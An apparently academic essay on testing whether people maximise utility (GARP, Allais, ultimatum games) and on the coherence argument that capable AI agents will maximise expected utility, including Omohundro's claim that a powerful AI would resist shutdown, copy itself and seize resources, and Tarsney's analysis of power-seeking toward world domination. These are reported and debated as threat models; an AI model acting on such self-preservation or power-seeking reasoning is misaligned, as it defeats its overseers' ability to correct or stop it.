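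But he could have done this for any two purchases, and he can do it again next week. Another analyst suggests that the shopper takes a high price as a sign of quality. His explanation also abandons the original hypothesis, since price now affects how much she values a packet, but it implies that she will keep buying the more expensive drink, so he is wrong if she buys the cheaper one in week 3.

### Tests that random choosers fail

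Passing a test is evidence of maximising only if people who do not maximise would often fail it. Economists call a test's ability to detect such people its power.

Some familiar evidence does little to distinguish utility maximisation from random choice. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, describe experiments in which rats and pigeons worked levers for food. When a food's price rose and the experimenters adjusted the budget so that the animal could still afford its old diet, 87 per cent of the rats and 81 per cent of the pigeons took less of that food, as the theory predicts. But Becker showed in 1962 that demand also falls as price rises when people choose at random. *Tests of Competing Theories of Consumer Choice and the Representative Consumer Hypothesis* (1987) cites his model as the most prominent of its kind.

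Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend on two goods that cost $1 each, and picks at random among the combinations that use up her money. On average she buys 4 of each. If the first good's price doubles and her budget rises to $12, she can still afford 4 of each. But picking at random, she now spends an average of $6 on each good, so her average demand for the first falls to 3 even though she has no preferences.

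Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used random choice of this kind as a benchmark for tests such as GARP. The tester calculates how often a shopper who picks at random from each week's affordable combinations would violate the axiom. If prices stay the same and only income changes, the two weeks' budgets never cross and she cannot violate it. In the tea and coffee example, she violates it only if each week's purchase was also affordable in the other week. A third of each week's possible combinations meet this condition, so the chance of a violation is ⅓ × ⅓, or one in nine. Because a random shopper would pass eight times out of nine, a pass is very weak evidence for the hypothesis, although a failure would refute it as stated.

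A stricter test needs more choices from budgets that cross. Harbaugh and colleagues gave 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 undergraduates eleven lists, each with three to seven combinations of potato chips and fruit juice. Participants circled their favourite on each list, knowing they would receive one of their choices. Because they made all the choices in one sitting and received only one snack, the experimenters could reasonably assume that their tastes did not change between choices.

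Among the second graders, who were about seven years old, 26 per cent made no choices that violated GARP, compared with 62 per cent of the sixth graders and 65 per cent of the undergraduates. In a simulation that picked at random but matched how often the participants as a whole chose each combination, only 2 per cent of the simulated participants had no violations. The test could therefore have counted against the hypothesis, as it did for about a third of the undergraduates.

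Most of the violations wasted little of the budget. Economists measure this waste with an index, also Afriat's, on which a score of 1 means that a person's inconsistent choices waste none of her budget. The tea and coffee shopper scores 0.5, because each week she could have spent half as much and bought the bundle that her choice in the other week showed she preferred. The children and students averaged between 0.93 and 0.96, compared with 0.75 for the simulated choosers. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried the experiment on economics graduate students and faculty, but these participants recognised the theory and cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than getting the snacks they liked.

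Other experiments have found different rates of violation. Reinhard Sippel asked 42 students to choose among eight goods under ten different budgets, and 24 of them violated GARP. James Andreoni and John Miller asked 142 students to divide money between themselves and another person, and varied the price of giving. Only 9 per cent violated GARP at all. This experiment bears on Prattis's example of someone who gives up money to help others. A formalist who says that this person values helping can also predict that she will give consistently as the price of giving changes, and her choices may prove him wrong.

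How much to conclude from a pass is a matter of judgement. *Are consumers rational?* proposes that economists should not treat a record as utility maximisation unless they can distinguish it from random behaviour. Ruling out random behaviour still establishes little about how a person chooses, because a shopper who always spends half her money on each good never violates GARP, whether she weighs up the alternatives or follows a habit.

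### Gambles and divided sums

GARP tests whether some utility function fits a person's choices. Expected utility theory also requires the person's utility for a gamble to be an average of her utilities for its outcomes. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised choices that test this requirement. In a study published in 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with smaller hypothetical sums, in Israeli pounds.

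Participants first chose between 2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Eighty-two per cent took the certain sum. They also chose between a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 and a 34 per cent chance of 2,400, and 83 per cent preferred the chance of 2,500. Most people therefore made the more popular choice both times.

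Let nothing have a utility of 0. Someone who takes the certain sum in the first problem, and is not indifferent, must have

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), and so 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500).

If she prefers the chance of 2,500 in the second problem, then 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400). This contradicts the inequality implied by her first choice, whatever the shape of her utility curve. The second problem is the first with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 removed from both options, which should not change her preference if she satisfies independence.

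The result refutes the claim that these people maximise the expected utility of money, but they could still have a complete and transitive ranking of the four gambles, since the two choices do not form a cycle. Mongin treats expected utility theory as clearly falsifiable and notes that many writers think experiments have already falsified it.

Payoff maximisation is narrower still, and the ultimatum game tests it. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who maximises money should accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

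Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and first reported the results in 2001. Players usually divided a sum worth a day's wages or more, anonymously and only once. The average offer ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga came close to the prediction for second players, rejecting only one of 21 offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players rejected offers of more than half. The researchers linked these rejections to local gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more, contrary to the view that markets make people purely self-interested.

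The rejections are the clearest evidence, because someone who turns down a day's pay is not maximising money. A generous offer is harder to interpret, since a selfish proposer might make one for fear of rejection. Hodgson reports that some economists, including Ken Binmore, maintain that people come close to maximising payoffs when the rewards are large enough and they have time to learn the game. Henrich's players had only one attempt each, so his results do not settle that narrower claim.

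Herbert Gintis, one of Henrich's co-authors, did not think such results counted against utility maximisation. He argued that people who care about fairness can still have consistent preferences, and that evolution has given them instincts and drives that make their behaviour consistent. Andreoni and Miller's results give his argument limited support. The rejections alone don't support it, because if players had accepted every offer, he could have explained that by saying they wanted money.

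### Who may split the options

All of these tests depend on someone deciding which options are the same. Dasgupta and colleagues consider this the real obstacle to testing, not the form of the hypothesis. They describe a man who eats stew on cold days and salad on hot ones. Like Hodgson's diner, who switched from steak to fish, he looks inconsistent only to an observer who leaves out what changed between meals.

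They take another case from Amartya Sen. A guest takes an apple from a tray that holds several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange when the tray holds several oranges and only one apple. If his options are "apple", "orange" and "pear", no single ranking fits his choices, because he prefers an apple to an orange when pears are on offer and an orange to an apple when they are not. But taking the last apple would be rude. If "take one of several apples" and "take the last apple" are different options, his choices fit a ranking that puts an orange below one of several apples but above the last apple. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about what the chooser is trying to do.

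Removing an option that a player would not have chosen can change what he chooses. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a game in which a player picks *a* when *a*, *b* and *c* are available, but picks *c* when *b* is withdrawn. He wants the highest payoff in both cases. Withdrawing *b* changes what his opponent expects him to do, and therefore what the opponent does, so *a* no longer leads to the same outcome. An observer who records only the player's moves will think he is inconsistent.

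Dasgupta and colleagues conclude from such cases that observers outside a fully controlled setting can never refute the maximisation hypothesis by itself. Whenever they find a violation, they may have described the options wrongly, and there are infinitely many other descriptions to try. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again. It rules out a conclusive refutation, but a scientist can still have good reason to think one description is right. Hodgson's two versions of Z show how easily an analyst can explain away a violation if nobody asks for such a reason.

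In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest's distinction meets this condition, because a wish not to be rude is a good reason to prefer one of several apples to the last one. Tea in week 1 and tea in week 2 count as the same outcome if only the date differs, but as different outcomes if the shopper's doctor advised her between the two weeks to stop drinking tea.

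Broome's own example is harder to settle. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering in the Rockies, because heights frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he picks the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after refusing the mountains counts as a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. Broome's rule allows this distinction only if it is rational to mind having been a coward. Someone who thinks no preference is irrational would allow every such distinction, and Broome argued that transitivity would then not limit anyone's choices.

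The rule therefore requires a judgement about what is rational, and two observers may disagree about it. It also sets a standard for good reasons, while a psychologist may want to predict people who have bad ones. An experimenter can avoid both problems by splitting the options according to what the person himself cares about, if she states the split before he makes the choices she will use as a test. If she thinks the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, she can predict that he will take it when he is alone. If he also leaves it in his own kitchen, with nobody else coming to eat, her explanation is wrong.

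## The argument that capable AI agents will maximise expected utility

Economists test whether people maximise utility by looking for choices that no utility function can fit. Some AI researchers use the same kind of choice to argue that capable agents will choose as if maximising expected utility. Preferences are coherent if one utility function can represent them. These researchers reason that an agent with incoherent preferences can lose money or other resources without gaining anything in return, and that a capable agent will remove such faults. Researchers call this the coherence argument.

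The argument seemed to offer a way to predict what very capable AI systems would do before anyone had built one. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) warned that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous if it were powerful enough and carelessly designed. It would resist being turned off, because it could not win games while off, and it would copy itself to other machines and take resources. Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI to develop such tendencies, however it was built.

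### How an agent can trade itself into a loss

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any of these goods for one it prefers. It starts with A and $10.

| Trade | What the agent gives up | What it gets | What it then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | C and $9 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | B and $8 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | A and $7 |

The agent preferred what it got in every trade, yet it now has the good it started with and $3 less. A trader could repeat the three offers until the agent's money ran out. Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic with circular preferences over three job contracts who slips a dean $20 for each exchange and ends up with the first contract again, $60 poorer. The book also gives a version in which the agent pays only for the last trade, which is enough to leave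 it worse off.

An agent with circular preferences can lose resources even without a trader to exploit it. Omohundro points out that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and fuel driving in circles.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, extended the argument to inconsistent exchange rates in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, at 4 apples each, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy, in this case not trading, would have left her better off in some respect and worse off in none.

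In a second example, Robert, a hospital administrator, wants only to save as many lives as possible within his budget. He could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant and not the machine, he could switch, save two more lives and have $900,000 to spare. Once he has made all such improvements, his choices will look as if he puts a consistent price on a life, except where an option costs more than he has left. Robert needn't have any price in mind. If he accepts every option that costs up to $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, any price in between fits his choices.

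Yudkowsky treats probabilities in the same way. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and 70 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. If she buys both, she spends $1.30 and gets back $1 however the coin lands.

The argument doesn't specify what an agent should value. Alice could avoid her loss by trading oranges at 2 apples each or at 4, as long as she always used the same rate.

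Omohundro also explained why he expected AI to become coherent when people have not. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on the faults that someone is currently exploiting. An AI that can rewrite its own program could look for every fault that anyone might exploit, and would have a reason to remove each one if doing so took few enough resources. He thought the limit of this process was the rational agent of economic theory.

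Yudkowsky was more cautious, because perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He argued instead that a powerful AI would look coherent to us, since we would be unlikely to find a mistake that it had missed. This prediction is testable, because anyone who led such a system around a money pump would refute it. But if nobody succeeded, we still wouldn't know what the system was maximising, or whether it was pursuing anything at all.

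### A robot that only twitches

In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the coherence argument does not show that capable agents will have goals. His objection relies on assigning utilities to histories, which are full records of what an agent has observed and done.

For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history in which all the agent's actions are the ones the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy always produces a history worth 1, even if chance affects what happens to the agent, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. Every policy therefore maximises the expected value of some utility function.

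We have to assign utility to whole histories rather than to single actions. Suppose a robot gets a point each time it takes the action its policy prescribes, and its policy is to twitch at every step, which will make it fall off a table and break at step 3. Following this policy would score 3 points. Staying still at step 3 and then twitching safely until step 100 would score 99, so the policy would not be the best one. If we score only complete histories, the robot gets no points if it departs from the policy even once.

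Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent with a randomly generated policy. All are perfect maximisers by this construction, and nobody can exploit them, because they aren't trying to keep anything. Yet none is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, which means organising behaviour to bring about particular outcomes. The construction applies to AI the trivially true claim that any record of choices fits some utility function.

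Shah's twitching robot is something like a random number generator wired to a motor. If it breaks down, we assign a utility of 1 to the history in which it breaks down at that moment. A robot that tries to twitch as often as possible is different, because it would have reason to protect itself and acquire spare parts.

Shah objected that some writers seemed to derive the danger of goal-directed AI from mathematics. He did not deny that such AI would be dangerous, and he thought people would probably build it. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is mostly about lotteries. In a world without chance it requires little more than a transitive ranking, and it is hard to see how transitivity alone could make a machine seize power. Omohundro's conclusion depends on an assumption near the start of his talk, where he defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal.

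### What utility may depend on

The agent that traded its way from A and $10 to A and $7 also maximises a utility function over histories, one that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes those three trades and 0 to every other history. On this account it has lost nothing, because it got exactly the series of trades it wanted.

The charge of irrationality makes sense only if we restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose the agent's utility depends only on what it holds at the end, and more money is better. Write u(A, 10) for its utility if it ends with A and $10. If it treated each trade as the last, its choices require

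u(C, 9) ≥ u(A, 10), u(B, 8) ≥ u(C, 9) and u(A, 7) ≥ u(B, 8).

Together these give u(A, 7) ≥ u(A, 10), which contradicts the assumption that more money is better, so no utility function of this kind fits the agent's behaviour. The contradiction is simpler if the agent knew in advance which trades were coming, since it could have refused all three and kept $10.

A maximiser could still end up with A and $7 through bad luck. It might have given up A because it expected someone to offer it something much better for C, and then traded back to A when that offer never came. To rule this out, a tester has to know what the agent expected, or tell it about the offers beforehand.

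The restriction to final holdings can't be a general requirement of rationality, because sensible people also care about how things happen. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) points out that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but hasn't been tricked. Similarly, a chess player who wants to win without cheating cares about the moves as well as the final position. Utility functions over final states leave out some of what people value, whereas utility functions over histories can fit any behaviour. Using histories is an extreme case of option individuation, since any difference between two series of events makes them different options.

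Another possible justification is that most utility functions over histories are too complicated for any machine to act on. If an agent makes one of two possible observations at each step, 100 steps allow about 10³⁰ sequences of observations, and an arbitrary policy needs a separate instruction for each one. No physical device could store such a list. This limit excludes nearly all policies, but it doesn't exclude the twitching robot's, because the robot follows a simple rule.

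In a review of Shah's argument, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed that the theorems do not imply goal-directed behaviour, but read Yudkowsky as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. Kosoy conceded that this claim has little content without further constraints, and concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions for studying goal-directed agents. Kosoy thought such agents were still worth studying because they are the main source of danger from AI and may also be needed to defend against it.

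### Whether incoherent agents would change

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, objected that Shah had shown only what is logically possible, and that the coherence argument could still make some behaviour more likely. She also thought that an agent's behaviour is not enough to tell whether the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce the behaviour.

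She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is likely to move once the couple agrees. Similarly, a twitching creature might have conflicting urges that it would resolve if it could. An observer can invent a utility function that fits the twitching, but the conflict would remain.

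In a more realistic example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at the start, and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it only wants better memberships and lower costs, and weighs them differently from one decision to the next, both it and its makers have a reason to change how it decides. Rival products that waste less money will also have an advantage.

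Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because a coherent agent wastes less effort undoing its own work. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls.

Grace is careful not to say that the pressure is strong. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not stopped people from making inconsistent choices in Allais's problems. She was also the primary author of AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which lists the conditions for an agent to correct itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth the trouble. The agent must also see the loss as a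 reason to change. An agent that has paid $3 over three trades and ended up where it started might instead conclude that losing the $3 was good, because each trade was an improvement.

Shah largely accepted Grace's argument as it applies to agents that already have goals in a weak sense, meaning some drive towards certain outcomes at least some of the time. They agreed that coherence may push such an agent to pursue outcomes more consistently, and that nobody knew how strongly. This pressure probably doesn't exist for something with no goals at all. Shah still doubted the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals.

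Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on Grace's essay, thought neither side had explained what it means for a real agent to be a maximiser. If we define preferences by behaviour, Shah's construction applies. Grace referred to preferences inside the agent, but when she tried to define them, she fell back on a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes. Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they are injured badly enough, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

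Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a proof that doctors should ration care as if patients had health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that such a system could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he thought it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolism. He feared that researchers who use utilities to reason about AI design were making the same mistake.

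Ronny Fernandez suggested a way to test whether a system is a maximiser without looking inside it. The system counts as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility. A program that predicts the twitching robot only needs to print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of every possible movement and picked the one with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate. The utility function that rewards whatever the robot does is useless for prediction, because we can't write it down until we know what the robot will do.

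Shah thought this was a good account of how people use the idea of a goal, but not enough to show that AI is dangerous. Many people who know little about computers find it easiest to think of their laptops as wanting things, yet have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Whether a goal is the best explanation may therefore depend on how much the observer knows.

### Preferences with gaps

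In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step in the coherence argument. He argued that the theorems its supporters cite do not show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects their axioms with maximising expected utility, not with avoiding losses. Money pump arguments are meant to show that an agent that violates the axioms will lose out, but they rely on further assumptions about how agents choose when facing a series of offers.

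Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make the agent prefer the egg. If the agent still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which means it neither prefers one item to the other nor ranks them as equal.

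A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and swaps it for the album, since it has no reason to refuse. The trader then offers to swap the egg back for the album if the agent pays a $1 fee. The agent has no preference here either, so it may accept and end up with the egg and a dollar less. It can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It has already given up the egg without a fee, so it refuses the egg with a fee and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg with a fee to the album.

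Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent with gaps from every money pump of this kind if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can plan ahead. The rule does not help the agent with circular preferences over A, B and C, which can stop trading only by acting against one of its preferences. So on his argument the original money pump still works, but it does not follow that a capable agent must be able to rank everything. This also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

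Completeness is testable if utility depends only on what the agent ends up with. Suppose we give two copies of an AI agent one choice each. One copy takes the album rather than the egg plus a dollar, and the other takes the egg rather than the album. If both copies maximised the same utility function, the album would be worth at least as much as the egg plus a dollar, and the egg at least as much as the album. The egg alone would then be worth at least as much as the egg plus a dollar, which is impossible if the agent values money. Yet neither copy has given up anything it preferred. An experimenter would have to repeat the choices with many copies to rule out a mistake.

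Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues agree with Thornley in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They add that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences, only that the gaps can be filled consistently. They also think coherence may not be worthwhile, citing Adam Bales's 2023 argument that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. An agent with 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs to keep consistent, even before it considers lotteries. If nobody ever offers it a circle of trades, keeping those pairs consistent gives it no protection.

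For many utility functions, no known method finds the best choice in a reasonable time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that agents with a large class of utility functions cannot feasibly make choices that satisfy the axioms. Such an agent might do better by its own standards if it approximated the best choice and accepted some inconsistency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that the difficulty might disappear if advanced AI had vast resources, or if every problem whose answers are easy to check turned out to be easy to solve.

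If coherence is optional, designers could deliberately leave gaps in an agent's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI assistant that scores points for carrying out its current instruction, and whose utility is its total score. Because it can compare every sequence of instructions, it has a reason to persuade its user to give it easy instructions. They propose an assistant that ranks the ways of carrying out a given sequence of instructions but has no preference between different sequences. This assistant would still try to do each job well, but would have no reason to steer its user towards easier jobs.

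### What a maximiser would do

Even if capable agents do maximise expected utility, their behaviour depends on what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function, so researchers must add assumptions about the function before they can predict much.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much can be derived from a few weak assumptions. He calls expected utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption" and doubts the coherence arguments for it, but adopts it to see what follows. He then imagines drawing an agent's utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome and rules out no utility function, but the agent is almost certain to care about something. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over final outcomes.

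If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow warned that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results are not tautologies, except in the sense that all mathematical truths are, but accepts that they are elementary. They are also hard to apply, since most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others.

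He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can press one of two buttons. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving the other three at ⅙ each.

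| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | ⅚ |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | ⅓ | ½ |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. No single ranking of the buttons by power predicts both choices. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know something about how it came to have its utility function.

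Tarsney makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could be better than absolute power for a maximiser, whatever it values, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. He therefore thinks his results are more informative about a superhuman AI that could dominate the world than about one of many AI agents competing in a world like ours. He adds that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough, so this prediction also depends on how we individuate options.

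### Goals that come from training

A separate argument for expecting goal-directed AI concerns how developers build it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and the training process strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the score depends on results, such as whether a program works or a proof is correct, training will tend to remove strategies that go in circles. Yudkowsky, replying to Shah's objection some years later, argued that this is why the utility functions over histories don't matter in practice. An agent could in principle want to trade apples for bananas, bananas for cherries, and cherries for apples, but training on outcomes would eliminate any such desire that got in the way of results.

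This argument relies on claims about what developers will reward and what training does to a system, and evidence could show either claim to be wrong. It doesn't need a theorem about coherence, and it gives the missing reason for restricting utility to outcomes. Shah accepts arguments of this kind. He has since become more inclined to expect goal-directed AI, because he now thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce powerful AI, although he isn't sure that such training leads to goals.

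Participants in the debate still disagree about how far the restriction holds. One imagined a class of teenagers playing a mock stock market who don't care how much pretend money they end up with and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They would leave plenty of easy profits for anyone who wanted them. Another participant answered that these players would soon run out of money and consistent traders would then set the prices, making the market coherent despite its incoherent members.

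The reply works because the game takes money away from players who waste it. An AI agent is under similar pressure only if its training penalises waste. Developers can also reward an agent for how it reaches a result. An agent trained to finish a task without lying may accept a worse result to avoid a lie, and a utility function over final results alone would not fit that choice. A function that also penalised lies might fit, and the agent would still contradict it by lying when honesty would have worked just as well.

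## The view that a goal is real when it helps to predict

Fernandez suggests judging whether a system is a maximiser by how well that assumption predicts its behaviour. This resembles an older view in philosophy, that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming so lets us predict its behaviour better, or more briefly, than we otherwise could. A claim that a system has a goal can therefore turn out to be wrong, because the predictions may be no better than guesses.

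### Patterns worth betting on

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system, using a chess-playing computer as an example. From the physical stance, we work out its next move from the state of its circuits, which *Intentional Systems* (1971) dismisses as pointless and herculean. From the design stance, we use our knowledge of how the program is meant to work. From the intentional stance, we assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and predict that it will make a good move. Dennett later remarked that the intentional stance usually rules out only ninety per cent of the legal moves, but it takes a few seconds and no knowledge of electronics.

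In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts such a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. He printed pictures of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, then changed some of the dots at random. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. The description "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88…" is shorter if there are few exceptions. With enough noise, the list of exceptions becomes so long that this description is no shorter than the full list.

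Naming the picture "F" and sending that one letter does not compress it, because a system that can name every possible picture of 900 dots needs 2⁹⁰⁰ names, most of them about 900 bits long. A utility function that rewards a robot for whatever it does also compresses nothing, because writing it down takes as long as listing what the robot does.

A shorter description may be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. Dennett compares prediction to betting. Someone who bets on a real pattern and allows for its error rate will make money, whereas nobody has got rich by betting on astrology. Two people can also profit from different patterns in the same data. Suppose Brown and Jones have different accounts of what Ella believes and wants. They bet on whether she will order steak or lobster, and although they disagree, over the years they win about equally often. Dennett thinks there may be no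 deeper fact about which account is true.

Dennett's standard may seem too generous. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark*, he sometimes extended the intentional stance to thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects that talk of wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than the setting. This rule already predicts everything it does, so adding a desire for warmth doesn't improve the prediction. An animal that gets water by digging one day and following a herd the next is a better candidate for having wants, because "it wants water" connects behaviour that no simple rule about its movements would cover.

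### Scoring a goal by its predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Its example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. We measure how far its movements are directed at the cheese as follows.

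1. Name the decision, here the direction the mouse takes, and the outcome its utility may depend on, here whether it gets the cheese.
2. Propose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it.
4. Pick whichever of these policies best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with random guesses.

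The third step allows for mice that pursue cheese imperfectly. The most random policy is the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how uncertain the choices are. Choosing this policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its utility function and how well it does.

For a single decision, these policies all have the same form. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β is a number called the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the model chooses at random. As β rises, it chooses the best action more and more reliably, and if β is negative, it favours the worst one. The score is

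MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)].

Here s is the situation, d is the action the agent takes in it, n is the number of available actions, and π_β(d | s) is the probability the model gave to that action. The average is over the agent's actual behaviour. The logarithm is 0 if the model gave the action a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as that probability falls. Subtracting ln(1/n) removes the score that random guessing would get.

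Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.9. The model predicts this best when β is ln 3, or about 1.10, because it then gives that move a probability of 0.9. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.325. A guesser who gives each direction a probability of ½ scores ln ½ ≈ −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

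A mouse that always takes the cheese scores 0.69, because the model's predictions approach certainty as β grows without limit. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, because no value of β makes the model's predictions better than guessing. A mouse that takes the cheese with probability 0.8, the case MacDermott and colleagues work through, scores 0.19.

We can read the score as the average evidence each decision provides for the goal over random choice. Suppose the mouse takes the cheese on nine runs out of ten. The model with β = ln 3 gives that exact series a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, while random choice gives it 1 in 1,024. The series is therefore about 40 times as probable if the mouse is pursuing the cheese as it is if the mouse is choosing at random.

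If we don't know the utility function, we search for the one that gives the highest score. For the mouse and the cheese there are only three possibilities, because the units of utility make no difference. The mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it, or be indifferent. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network. A program adjusts the network and β to improve the predictions. It raises β when the agent obtains more utility than the model predicted, and lowers β when the agent obtains less. The search may miss the best function, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

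They tried both procedures on agents that cross a windy grid of 40 squares to reach a goal beside a cliff. They scored the best policy for each goal size against its own goal, and the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when the goal grew from one square to four. A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming for it. When the program had to search for the utility function, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the full goal did. For the one-square goal, the search reached a score of only 34.3, while the true utility function gives 37.8, so the search evidently missed a better candidate.

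### Choosing the candidates

A high score, like a pass on GARP, is informative only if some policies would have scored low, and this depends on which utility functions we allow. The table gives the scores of four mice that never act at random.

| How the mouse moves | Score if utility depends only on getting the cheese | Score if utility may depend on each move in each situation |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
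| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 |

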